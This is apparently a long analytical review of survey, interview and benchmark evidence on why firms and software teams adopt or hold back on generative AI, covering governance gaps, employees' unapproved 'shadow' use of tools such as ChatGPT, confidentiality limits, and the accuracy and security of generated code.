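For its *AI Adoption Research* (2026), the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked both firms that used AI and firms that did not about barriers. Interviewers telephoned 3,500 private firms with at least five employees between February and May 2025 and spoke to the person responsible for technology. Only 16% of the firms used AI. Among all firms, 71% said they had not identified a use for it, 60% cited limited skills, 28% unclear regulation and 22% ethical concerns.

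In its summary, DSIT describes ethical concerns as the most significant barrier because 80% of the firms that named them rated them as somewhat or very significant, a larger share than for any other barrier. However, only a small group of firms named them. Multiplying that 80% by the share of all firms that named ethical concerns gives about 18% of firms with a significant ethical barrier, compared with about 36% with a significant skills barrier and 44% with no identified use.

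Firms that already used AI gave different answers when DSIT asked what kept them from using it more widely:

| Barrier | All firms: adopting AI | AI users: wider use |
|---|---|---|
| No identified use | 71% | 30% |
| Limited skills | 60% | 54% |
| Lack of tools for developing AI models | 48% | 37% |
| Unclear regulation | 28% | 26% |
| Cost | 23% | 25% |
| Ethical concerns | 22% | 24% |
| Nothing is technically in the way | 3% | 21% |

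Once a firm has found a use for AI, the largest barrier shrinks by more than half, but regulation, cost and ethics barely change as barriers. Large firms using AI were more likely to name regulation (39%) and ethical concerns (34%), perhaps because they have more lawyers to raise these issues.

Accuracy was not among DSIT's options either, but firms raised it in the 100 follow-up interviews. When they could talk freely about using AI safely, the most common challenges were data security and the accuracy of the output. Most said that these concerns had not prevented or delayed deployment. In the survey, only 2% of AI-using firms named data protection as a barrier to wider use. It appears in that list but not in the list of barriers to adoption, which suggests that DSIT did not offer it as an option and created the item from answers that respondents volunteered.

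DSIT acknowledges that its survey cannot detect shadow use, because the person in charge of technology may not know about it. That person may also know little about coding tools. Barriers were significant for 32% of firms that used or planned to use agentic AI, compared with 18% for text generation, but only 194 firms answered about agentic AI, and they came from every industry.

The US Census Bureau asks firms that do not expect to use AI in the next six months why not. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that the most common answer in the state was that AI was "not applicable" to the business, followed by a lack of knowledge about what it can do. The state's rate of AI use is within about a percentage point of the national rate. In the information sector, which includes publishers, broadcasters and telephone companies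 as well as software companies, only 34% of businesses using generative AI had employees who used it for coding or debugging.

The Census figures that Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* come from about 117,000 responses, though the response rate was only around 10%. They estimate that 18% of US firms use AI, rising to 50–60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Survey wording can change the results a great deal. A Federal Reserve note (2026) cites a comparison of 16 US surveys whose estimates of AI use at work in mid-2024 ranged from about 5% to 40%.

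### Firms that have already invested

S&P Global, which sells market data and research, surveyed 1,006 people online in October and November 2024. Its report, *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), lists the five most common challenges with AI initiatives as confidence in accuracy (29%), budget (29%), staff resistance (28%), customer resistance (27%) and skill shortages (27%). A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nearly three points, so the five are effectively tied.

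The 29% in S&P Global's report covers AI initiatives in general, including older rule-based systems, although the report's summary presents it as an obstacle to generative AI. For generative AI, the two main challenges were data privacy and security risks, at 38% each. So respondents put compliance and security ahead of accuracy for the kind of AI that developers use, although the two questions offered different lists of answers. Bias and fairness were less common concerns.

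Some of what managers report as "staff resistance" may be developers' complaints about accuracy. One senior manager at a software firm told S&P Global that many people there refused to use AI in their coding and seemed "almost religiously opposed" to it, but admitted to not knowing why. Without knowing the reason, the manager could not tell whether a developer opposed AI on principle or had stopped using an assistant after it invented a library.

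The survey also found that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives before production rose from 17% to 42% in a year. Companies with above-average failure rates were 36% more likely to name staff resistance as a concern. Resistance might cause projects to fail, or staff might resist projects that were already going badly. The survey was conducted before coding agents were ordinary commercial products, so its ranking may be out of date for software teams.

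According to AI World, a November 2025 McKinsey Global Institute analysis of the US market found that 90% of organisations invest in AI but fewer than 40% report a tangible effect. The institute attributes this to firms adding tools to existing processes without redesigning the work. If it is right, some of the firms that report a "lack of skills" are short of people who can reorganise a process, and training staff to write better prompts would not help them much.

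Evidence other than surveys also suggests that skills matter. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, studied job advertisements and used a language model to classify executives' statements in earnings calls, where listed companies present their results to investors. Firms that did more remote hiring during the pandemic because of local competition for workers later advertised more jobs involving generative AI. A rise of 10 percentage points in remote hiring led to a rise of 0.4 points in the share of advertisements for such jobs. Schubert attributes this to the technical and managerial skills and the digital systems that remote work required firms to acquire. In the calls, executives mentioned data infrastructure, cloud access and security as investments that support generative AI. Executives have more reason to tell investors about investments than about obstacles, so the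 calls are better evidence of what helps adoption than of what hinders it.

### Vendor surveys on rules and checking

Several 2026 surveys focus on software teams, and a common theme is that governance has not kept up with the use of generative AI. Governance here means a company's rules on which tools people may use, who checks the output and what the company records. At least two of these surveys were paid for by companies that sell tools for checking or managing code.

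In the most detailed survey, the research firm UserEvidence questioned 831 software engineers and DevOps staff (people who release and run software) in March 2026 for Black Duck, which sells tools that scan code for security flaws and open-source components. Mascellino (2026) reports in *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind* that 97% used coding assistants, but only 30% described their governance as complete and a quarter had no AI coding policy. The most common sources of friction were manual code review (52%), security testing (51%) and reworking generated code (48%). All three involve checking or fixing code, and Black Duck sells security testing. Its business probably influenced the choice of questions, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

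In Black Duck's survey, 90% of teams with full governance reported a major efficiency gain, against 44% of the others. Black Duck takes this as a reason to adopt guardrails, but the survey shows only a correlation. Well-funded, well-organised teams may be better at both writing rules and getting value from tools, and respondents who are pleased with AI may rate everything connected with it more generously. A stronger test would compare the same teams before and after they introduced rules.

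The heaviest users in the Black Duck survey were the most worried about security defects, but in the Stack Overflow poll, daily users were less likely than weekly users to name distrust as a barrier to learning with AI. Someone can trust a tool to explain a concept and still worry about how much of its code goes into a product.

Two other studies support the general picture in less detail. Hale (2026), in *GitLab study reveals AI code generation is outpacing controls*, reports GitLab's finding that governance is lagging and bottlenecks are moving downstream. GitLab sells a platform for storing, testing and releasing code, so it too gains if customers want more control. Cawley (2026), in *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*, reports a study's conclusion that verification "has not kept pace" with the shift to generated code.

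Research from outside the code-scanning industry also finds that many firms lack rules on AI. Friedrich and Kagerl (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben*, used a representative German panel of about 15,000 workplaces, surveyed between July and November 2025. Of these, 24% used generative AI, up from 5% in 2023. Only about half of the workplaces using it had introduced or planned rules on AI at work, and most relied on freely available tools. In DSIT's interviews, very few British firms had internal guidelines on responsible use. These firms come from all industries, so the findings don't confirm Black Duck's 30%, but they do show that reports of missing rules don't come only from vendors.

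### Why managers and developers rank barriers differently

| Who answered | First on the list | Accuracy | Law and data protection | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU firms that considered AI but don't use it | Lack of expertise, 70% | Not offered | Legal uncertainty 54%, data protection 53% | About 20% |
| UK firms using AI, on wider use | Limited skills, 54% | Not offered | Unclear regulation, 26% | 24% |
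| S&P Global respondents, on AI in general | Accuracy and budget, 29% each | 29% | Privacy 38%, security 38% (generative AI only) | Bias and fairness less common |
| Polish software workers | Inaccurate output, 64% | 64% | Compliance 58%, data leakage 45% | 52% |

The percentages aren't comparable across rows because the questions, options and kinds of AI differ, so the order within each row is more useful. Lack of skills is the most common barrier among both non-users and British users, but only 21% of the Polish software workers chose a shortage of skilled staff. Software firms employ people who can install and operate AI tools, and a coding assistant needs much less preparation than a system trained on a company's own data. The UK option about tools for developing AI models hardly applies to a team that buys a subscription.

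Non-users also have little experience of inaccurate output. They can worry about it, but they encounter legal questions first, because a lawyer can raise those before anyone has signed a contract. Developers encounter errors every day, and legal questions mostly as rules that someone else has made. This explains why developers rank accuracy first while firms rank compliance high. Both groups have valid concerns, so a company that asks only one of them will get an incomplete list of barriers.

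The figures on ethics are harder to explain. Only about a fifth of the EU firms that had considered AI gave ethics as a reason for not using it, yet *Why your employees aren't using AI* (Jones, 2026) reports Gallup data in which nearly half of workers who don't use AI have ethical objections or concerns about data privacy and security. The Gallup figure combines the two, so the ethical share could be much smaller. The gap may also arise because people answering for a company leave out ethical objections they see as private opinions, while employees answering a pollster have no reason to.

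## What interviews and case studies show inside companies

A developer who selects "regulatory compliance" in a survey may mean a law, a contract or a form still awaiting a signature. An interviewer can find out which by asking what happened. For *Between Policy and Practice*, Neumann, Bischof and colleagues (2026) held 17 online interviews of 30 to 45 minutes in three German organisations between March and May 2025. They also read the organisations' internal guidance on generative AI.

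### Three companies, three ways of governing tools

The companies appear under invented names. Dinoco is one of the world's largest car makers, and the interviewees there worked at a software site of about 450 people that develops cockpit software, among other things. Gray Matter Technologies (GMT), with about 150 employees, builds business software and web shops for outside clients. Insight Inc. is an eight-person consultancy that coaches teams at client companies, in this case banks.

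Only six of the 17 interviewees were software developers. The others were product owners, who decide what a team should build next, and coaches, who help teams organise their work. All seven from Insight were coaches, so the evidence on coding comes from the other two companies.

| | Dinoco | GMT | Insight Inc. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on tools | Compliance department and top management | Management and an expert group, under a written guideline | No formal process |
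| Tools the company licenses | GitHub Copilot, Microsoft Copilot | GitHub Copilot, Microsoft Copilot | ChatGPT |
| Use of ChatGPT | Unapproved, in "private time" | Unapproved, but the most-used tool | Approved, with some private accounts as well |

To avoid risk, Dinoco prefers established suppliers, and it licensed Copilot through its existing Office 365 contract. One advantage, according to a developer there, was that Dinoco had an agreement that its data would not be used to train the model. An employee with a private account could hardly negotiate that.

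GMT has the most elaborate rules. Its guideline sorts tools by the risk classes of the EU's AI Act (minimal, limited and high), and the company keeps a list of approved tools. The Act's classes reflect how much harm an AI system could do to people, so they are little help in deciding whether a coding assistant may see a client's source code. GMT therefore also needs its other criteria, such as protecting customer data and controlling which tools send usage data outside the company.

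GMT's employees have to find a suitable model themselves and check whether the company has approved it. If it has not, they must request an evaluation or look for an approved alternative. Some interviewees said this discouraged them from experimenting. Others feared awkward questions from their supervisors if they spent time on AI without producing results.

Insight has no comparable structure. One of its coaches said that people without formal guidelines "often rely on personal judgement, experience or informal principles", and interviewees wanted clear and legally sound guidance. *AI Tool Use and Adoption in Software Development by Individuals and Organizations* (Li, Arony and colleagues, 2024) had already reported this problem from 26 interviews with software practitioners, followed by a survey of 395 people. A lack of guidelines and training left practitioners unsure about privacy risks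 and limited how much they used the tools.

None of the three German companies taught its software teams how to use the tools. GMT's policy requires at least two training sessions a year, but some interviewees had never heard of them, and others said the sessions only explained the guideline.

### How ChatGPT moved into "private time"

Dinoco's compliance department has to approve new tools. Neumann and colleagues describe this requirement as a bottleneck but do not report how long approval takes. ChatGPT had not been approved, and no policy explicitly covered it, whereas both Copilot products had clear rules.

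Several developers in the study called ChatGPT their "first point of contact" for technical questions because they preferred one consolidated answer to a page of search results. Dinoco's coaches and product owners used ChatGPT more than its developers did. A developer with a question could wait for the compliance department, make do with Copilot, or open ChatGPT in a browser.

Under an informal agreement, developers would use ChatGPT in their "private time", but several interviewees said they used the paid version for work. The phrase let everyone avoid a confrontation, since the compliance department had not approved anything and the developers had not openly broken a rule.

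Dinoco is arguably worse off than if it had approved ChatGPT. Its agreement with the Copilot provider does not cover developers' private ChatGPT accounts, so if someone pastes in a faulty function, Dinoco has no contract governing what happens to that code and no record that it was shared. Employees are now responsible for following the rules, with little help from the company.

Slow approval only partly explains the use of unlicensed tools, since the developers already had two licensed ones. Neumann and colleagues found that data-protection rules sometimes kept realistic work content out of the licensed tools, which made them impractical and pushed people towards unlicensed ones. Rules meant to protect data can therefore lead people to put some of it into tools with less protection.

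Detailed rules did not prevent the use of unapproved tools at GMT, where ChatGPT was the most-used tool despite being unapproved. The company's guideline allows people to use AI-generated content only after two independent, authorised colleagues have reviewed it and approved it by email. A developer who accepts ten suggestions a day would need twenty approvals, each interrupting a reviewer's work. Neumann and colleagues call the rule unworkable because of the delay it would cause, but they do not count how often anyone followed it.

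At Insight, which licensed ChatGPT, employees sometimes used private accounts for the opposite reason. They moved sensitive topics to their own accounts to keep the data separate. Counting private accounts would not show that employees at Insight and Dinoco had quite different motives.

### How a larger company chose its tool

Dinoco got its AI tools from an existing supplier, and a less cautious company ended up doing much the same. *Integrating Generative AI Tools into Software Development* (Niemeijer, 2025), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, covers the second company, a technology firm based in Sweden, from March to August 2025 as it introduced Google's Gemini. The company has more than 3,000 employees, including over 400 software developers. All the developers could use Gemini in a browser, and 40 of them tested tools built into their code editors.

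The two people responsible for the choice, a systems architect and a platform manager, explained it in a joint interview. The architect stressed usability. The manager added that the company had to protect its intellectual property, and said it had chosen Gemini partly because other departments could use it too. Higher management mainly wanted productivity, and the manager thought a coding tool might also attract recruits. Niemeijer concludes that cost mattered less than compliance, productivity and fit with existing work. This account relies on their recollections of their own decision, but it is plausible for a company of this size.

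Legal concerns affected which tool the company chose much more than how it used the tool. The company had organised a hackathon but no formal training, and it judged the trial by participants' feedback. It had no measures of speed or quality because the architect thought it was too early to set them. The manager said the company had "no intention" of marking which code came from AI. Developers submit all code under their own names and, according to the architect, take responsibility for its quality.

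That is a defensible position, but it leaves the company without provenance. If a customer asks in three years' time whether a model wrote a particular function, the records will name a developer who may have forgotten or left. (The company later told Niemeijer that it would soon introduce formal training and update its policies.)

Niemeijer also surveyed developers, receiving 50 responses shortly after the launch and 40 about four months later. In the second survey, the median answer on whether they wanted to keep using generative AI was 5 out of 5. They were much more divided about how predictable the tools were and whether they felt confident using them for production code. People who had chosen to try the tools were the most likely to respond, so the enthusiasm is probably exaggerated, which makes the doubts about production code more significant.

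In the first survey, 54% of respondents said they had used generative AI for coding at least monthly before the company's pilot. Niemeijer does not record whose accounts they used or whether the code was for work, so this may include both unapproved use at work and hobby projects.

Participants at a September 2025 industry meeting on software supply-chain security also said it was hard to know which outside models to trust, and that teams often relied on company agreements and internal checks when they could not inspect a model themselves (*S3C2 Summit 2025-09*, 2026). They were concerned about what happens to the data that users enter. Relying on agreements favours large suppliers with existing contracts, whatever the quality of their tools.

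Small companies seem to face fewer of these constraints. *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry* (2026), based on 18 interviews followed by a survey, describes a "Compliance vs. Agility Dilemma" in which adoption patterns differ by company size.

### Shadow use in regulated organisations

Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, found behaviour similar to Dinoco's in organisations with much stricter obligations. In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 mostly senior people at 27 operators of water, energy and communications services, 13 of which were in the public sector. The interviews took place between December 2025 and April 2026 and covered whole organisations, not only software teams.

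Participants from 26 of the 27 organisations said shadow use was common. The other organisation had blocked unapproved tools early. The main reason was the time saved on routine work, and access was easy because anyone can open ChatGPT on a phone. In some organisations, staff took leaders' strong enthusiasm for AI as permission to experiment before there were any rules.

Regulated operators also plan their spending years ahead. One interviewee said that an organisation working in five-year cycles was "not nimble enough to take advantage of an emerging technology", and another described four-year regulatory cycles in which an unforeseen investment might have to wait. Meanwhile, staff used public tools, which some organisations tolerated for the time being. One participant expected to block these tools once staff had an approved one.

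Approved tools reduced shadow use but did not end it. By the time one organisation wrote its policy, people were already using ChatGPT, and "the inertia of that has continued". Slow approval therefore causes problems that outlast the delay, because people form habits while they wait.

In these accounts, software staff are a particular difficulty. Some developers installed tools or ran models before asking for approval, and administrators, who have the most access, "can install anything". One organisation reported a privacy breach in which somebody shared code material containing personal information with an AI tool. The best-known industry case of this kind is Samsung's. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that the company banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after employees uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot.

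Suppliers sometimes switched on new AI features in products that the organisations had already approved. Employees could then use AI that no one had assessed, with data they were entitled to see, without installing anything. An approval process that checks a product only once, when the organisation buys it, will miss these features.

Many interviewees doubted that blocking would work, since people can photograph a screen or use their own phones. Some thought it would make matters worse by pushing people onto devices the organisation cannot monitor. The interviewees were mostly managers explaining their own policies, so their preference for monitoring over blocking is partly a defence of what they already do.

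The participants also reported no unapproved use of AI agents. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because one of them admitted that colleagues had built their own systems for querying documents with AI, and that managers learned of these systems only when the builders wanted to share them.

### How common shadow use is

One participant in the Australian study estimated shadow use at "close to 80 or 90% of people". That figure is a guess, and the 27 operators interviewed, who were recruited through professional networks, are not a representative sample of Australian industry. The interviews are better evidence of the order of events, such as staff using ChatGPT before the policy existed.

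Fortune (2025) reported on an MIT study in which employees in more than 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools, while only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions. The study drew on a review of public AI projects, interviews with people from 52 organisations and survey answers from 153 senior leaders. The 90% is a share of companies, so it does not mean that nine in ten employees use personal AI tools.

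For developers, the most useful figure comes from a survey of more than 1,100 of them by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. Chatterjee, in *Shadow AI is already writing your code*, reports that 35% of developers reached AI tools through personal accounts and not through accounts that their employer had sanctioned. The share varied greatly by tool:

| Tool | Users on a personal account |
|---|---|
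| Perplexity | 63% |
| ChatGPT | 52% |
| GitHub Copilot | 17% |
| Amazon Q Developer | 17% |

The difference fits the German cases, where the companies licensed Copilot, which works inside the developer's editor, while people opened ChatGPT in a browser. The difference also suggests that most users of a company-provided tool use the company account.

A personal account is an imperfect sign of shadow use, though. Some employers allow personal accounts, and others have no AI policy to break, as in the Black Duck survey that Mascellino reported. Counting personal accounts would also miss a developer who may be breaking the rules on a company account by pasting customer records into an approved tool.

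Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* also finds that a third of employees use generative AI from personal accounts. Cyberhaven sells software that tracks company data, and its figures come from usage at its customers, so they do not depend on what employees are willing to admit. However, the figure covers all kinds of employees, and companies that buy such software may be more worried about data than most. Still, the two results are close enough that "about a third" is a reasonable estimate of the share of employees who use personal accounts.

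Other survey questions produce higher numbers. The software company Harness found that 52% of developers do not use tools approved by their IT department, according to ITPro's *Shadow AI is creeping its way into software development*, though this could include developers whose IT department has not approved any. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that two-thirds of office workers say they secretly use banned tools. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policy and 61% had avoided revealing their use. If so many people hide their use, figures based on admissions are likely to be too low.

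### Agents that work in trials but not in production

Companies face further obstacles after they approve AI tools. In *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) studied what happens when companies that already have AI tools want to give them more to do. They interviewed 16 practitioners from 12 companies, seven of which had more than 1,000 employees. They graded each company by the most advanced practice that was already part of its normal work, and recorded experiments separately.

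| Level | What it means | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People use AI on their own, without company provision | 0 |
| 1 | The company provides assistants, perhaps with some light use of agents | 7 |
| 2 | Agents carry out specific, limited tasks | 4 |
| 3 | People direct several agents that divide work among themselves | 1 |
| 4 | Agents build complete software from a general description | 0 |
| 5 | Agents monitor, repair and rewrite software themselves | 0 |

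No company was at level 0 because recruitment through professional networks favoured people who already knew about AI. The scale also hides shadow use, since it counts only a company's highest level. Dinoco would be at level 1 or above because it provides Copilot, no matter how many of its developers were using ChatGPT in their own time.

The levels are hard to compare with survey results. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 59% of respondents used agents at work, but a developer at a level 1 company who occasionally runs an agent from the command line would be counted in that figure. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues' findings suggest that little of this use has become part of company processes. Even at level 2, agents mostly wrote documentation, reviewed code or analysed faults, and people or tests checked their output before it went further. No participant reported an agent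 completing a whole stage of the delivery process alone.

Four of the 12 companies had experimental systems more advanced than anything they used in production. Four barriers came up repeatedly:

- Context: the knowledge an agent needs is scattered over code, requirements, design documents and regulations, and there is more of it than a model can take in at once.
- Proprietary content: models have seen little of a company's own programming languages, internal packages and hardware tools in training, so they handle them badly.
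- Unpredictable output: the same request can produce different results, and tests cannot show whether code does what its author intended.
- Confidentiality: some information may not leave the company's premises, which limits the choice of model.

The first two concern the information the agent has. A participant from a company that avoided AI for its embedded code (software that runs inside a device) said judging agents against developers was an "unfair comparison" because agents lack much of the information developers have. Part of the remedy is technical. Another company indexed its code and documents so that its agents could look things up, but keeping the index up to date as the code changed took a lot of maintenance.

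Better information does not solve the third barrier. One safety-regulated company built an experimental system in which several agents broke possible malfunctions into scenarios, rated their severity and produced a table of requirements, and a person made the final evaluation. The company could not use the system for safety-related work because nobody could document its limits, rather than because of observed errors. The rules require documented limits on a tool's behaviour, and the system's answers varied, so nobody could show in advance how wrong they might be.

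At level 1, two participants said that for complex or niche tasks it was "faster to write code from scratch" than to check generated code line by line and debug it. Participants at this level also feared losing track of their own code base as the tools produced code faster than people could review it.

The study had only one participant from each of four large companies, and other departments in those companies may work quite differently. The researchers relied on what participants told them and did not observe the work. They acknowledge that none of the four barriers is new. The study is more useful for showing how the barriers contribute to one another, most clearly in the case of confidentiality.

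### From confidentiality to a weaker model

The strongest models usually run on their suppliers' computers, so using them means sending code and documents outside the company. A company that isn't allowed to do this has to run a smaller model on machines it controls. Participants in Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues' study said that these local models were less capable than the larger cloud models. One company that used its own programming languages and hardware tried to adapt local models to them, but the work was costly and brought limited improvement.

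So developers at such a company get poorer suggestions and have more to correct. In a survey, they might tick "inaccurate outputs", although the cause is a confidentiality rule and a developer at another firm might find the same kind of task easy with a cloud model. Part of what practitioners report as an accuracy barrier may be a compliance barrier. The interviews show that this can happen, but not how much of the 64% in the Polish pilot it explains. The researchers also did not measure the gap in quality, which will change with each new generation of models that companies can run themselves.

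Confidentiality can also make the context barrier worse. One company in the study built a cloud search system that could read only documents stored in the cloud, so it could not use any that had to stay on the premises.

Local models do have the advantage that the company decides when they change. Participants needed earlier versions to remain available so they could reproduce old results, and a company that uses an outside supplier has to put this in the contract.

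*Banking Done Right* (2025) gives an example of this trade-off. It describes Ryt AI, an assistant for bank customers whose developers trained a small model with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). They call in-house development a regulatory requirement, because the bank must be able to verify the training data and control updates. They also concede that a bank could in principle host an open model, and mention speed as a reason for the small size, so the "requirement" is partly their own judgement. Ryt AI is not a coding tool, and its model can take in only about 8,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time. That may be plenty for a customer who wants to transfer money, but a coding assistant with the same limit could read only a few hundred lines of a bank's software at a time.

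Customers sometimes limit how companies use AI. In *Resilient strategies for reducing decision-making uncertainty in generative AI and LLM integration*, Rathnayake, Bandaranayake and colleagues report on 18 interviews at 16 organisations in countries including Finland, India and the United States. They found that customers were reluctant to accept AI because of worries about privacy and consent, and that the organisations also faced unclear governance and unreliable output.

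Confidentiality also limits what outsiders can learn about these problems. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) is a case study of a single developer working with AI agents on existing systems at the Brazilian bank Itaú Unibanco. Its authors did the work at the bank, and banking secrecy and confidentiality agreements keep the code, the agents' settings and the measurements private. Readers can ask for the method, subject to the bank's approval, but cannot check the results. This gap in the evidence matters because compliance barriers should be among the highest at banks.

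Strict regulation can also increase the number of people who have to check the output. One safety-regulated company in the study by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues required two evaluators for code review to reduce errors. GMT also requires two people to approve AI-generated content, but its rule applies to every piece of generated text or code, including a two-line suggestion that the developer may delete an hour later. The code review requirement is more practical because developers already expect to wait for a colleague at that step. Even so, it becomes harder to sustain as agents produce more code, since each additional change takes up two people's time.

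## Controlled tests of the accuracy of generated code

Developers complain about inaccurate output more than anything else, and controlled tests support this complaint. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on a test of whether a software project would accept a model's changes, the best result in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the tests behind Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models introduced a risky security flaw in about 44% of tasks. Models do far better when a test checks only whether the code works, so an error rate means little unless the reader knows what the test required.

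### How generated code goes wrong

If a developer asks a coding agent to let an online shop's customers enter a discount code, the result can fail in several ways, some much harder to notice than others.

Generated code may fail to run, for instance because it passes a date to a function that expects a number. The computer reports such errors within seconds, and an agent usually corrects them before a person sees the code. These failures have become rare, and according to The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026), AI can now write code that compiles (that the computer can translate into a working program) almost every time.

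An invented library is usually just as easy to notice, because it fails to install. But if criminals have published a malicious package under a name that models often invent, the installation succeeds and puts their code in the shop's checkout.

Other code passes its tests but doesn't do what was intended. For example, a shop may want to subtract the discount before tax, but the generated code subtracts it afterwards and the tests check only that the total goes down. The agent may also write a new price calculation when the code base already has one. Both calculations give the right answer today, but the next developer who changes a tax rate will probably update only one.

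Insecure code is the hardest to notice in normal use. The new feature might look up the discount by inserting the customer's input directly into a database command. Honest customers get the right price, but an attacker can type part of a command and read the customer records. Ordinary tests miss this because developers seldom write them to check for misuse.

### Passing tests and being accepted

Automated tests check only the behaviour that their writers thought to include. Maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, also consider whether a change solves the real problem, breaks something else, or leaves code that others can work with later.

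METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four active maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written pull requests without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that had passed the automated tests.

To find out how strict these reviewers were, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so a rejection doesn't prove that code is wrong. METR adjusted for this by expressing every result as a share of the result for human-written code. Even then, the models' success rate was about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the code than when automated tests did.

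Maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes shifted as the models improved. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of changes that maintainers accepted barely rose. But many changes that would once have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected only for code quality problems, such as ignoring the project's conventions. This is progress, but it leaves reviewers to find more of the faults because automated tests catch fewer of them.

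METR put the models at a disadvantage by giving them one attempt at each problem and no chance to respond to comments, which a human contributor would normally have. It also helped them by asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, several generations behind the current ones, so the "half" is probably out of date. METR found weak signs that acceptance by maintainers was improving more slowly than test scores, but these signs disappeared when it counted only the leading model of each period.

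### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

METR took its pull requests from SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of coding ability. The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A model receives the project's code and a description of the problem and writes a change, which an automated grader then tests.

OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and abandoned it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the cause was the models or the test. It audited the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark, or about 82 problems.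 If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would have scored no more than about 84%, so the leading models may already have been close to the highest possible score.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the problems and their solutions. Faulty tests lower a model's score and leaked solutions raise it, so readers cannot tell from a single score which effect is larger. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

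OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. After an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* concluded that about 30% were broken. Some had tests that required details the instructions never mentioned, and others had tests so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or solutions it had seen before.

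### Grading whether a change would be merged

Newer benchmarks are designed to copy the maintainer's judgement. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released one in June 2026. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each. The developers divided their criteria into hard requirements, which would stop them from merging a change, and softer points such as readability. A solution that misses any hard requirement scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

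One of the tasks shows how working code can still fail a task. The model had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in the program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and sent the rest straight to the error output. Users would see the same text either way, but if somebody later changed the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line of each would be saved. The maintainer had made using the function everywhere a hard requirement, so the solution scored zero.

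Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, sets a higher standard than the previous version. Its human-written solutions change 89% more lines on average, and graders give more weight to thoroughness. For example, when the instructions describe a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar place nearby, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, and Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 49.1% in November.

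The share of acceptable solutions must be at least as high as that score, because a solution that meets every hard requirement can still lose marks on softer points. Fable 5.2 therefore failed on at most 51% of attempts. The standard is also higher than the projects' own. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers had found mistakes in that change.

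Cognition's benchmark also has weaknesses. The company sells a product in the field it is testing. It said in June that it did not plan to publish the tasks, which keeps them out of training data but makes the grading hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page about the previous version, labels the benchmark "Not enough info".

The results also help show how much accuracy a company gives up when confidentiality rules limit it to models it can run itself, a question raised in the interviews. On the previous version of FrontierCode, Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, scored 44.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6%, a gap of about 10 points. On version 2.0 the scores were 17.7% and 45.5%, a gap of about 28 points. A bank that can't send its code outside may therefore lose little accuracy on small, clear tasks but a great deal on larger, loosely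 specified ones.

### Security flaws across model generations

Veracode, which sells tools for finding security flaws, has tested more than 100 models in four rounds. The latest round gave 11 new models 80 tasks. The best, GPT-5.5, produced secure code in 68% of them, while six others did so in only 50–53%. The average across all models was 56%, up from 55% before. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) concludes that security has stalled while other abilities have improved, and that models built for coding were no more secure than general ones.

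The average is weak evidence of a stall if it covers every model since testing began, as Veracode's wording suggests. If 100 older models averaged 55% and 11 new ones all reached 68%, the overall average would still be only 56%. The individual scores are better evidence of a stall, because more than half of the new models passed only about half of the tasks, so most of them did not share in the improvement.

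The testing also covered a shorter period than the four years given on Veracode's web page for the report. The press release describes four rounds of testing, and The Next Web puts the whole period at a year. The report appeared in July 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5.2, so it can't show whether the newest models do better.

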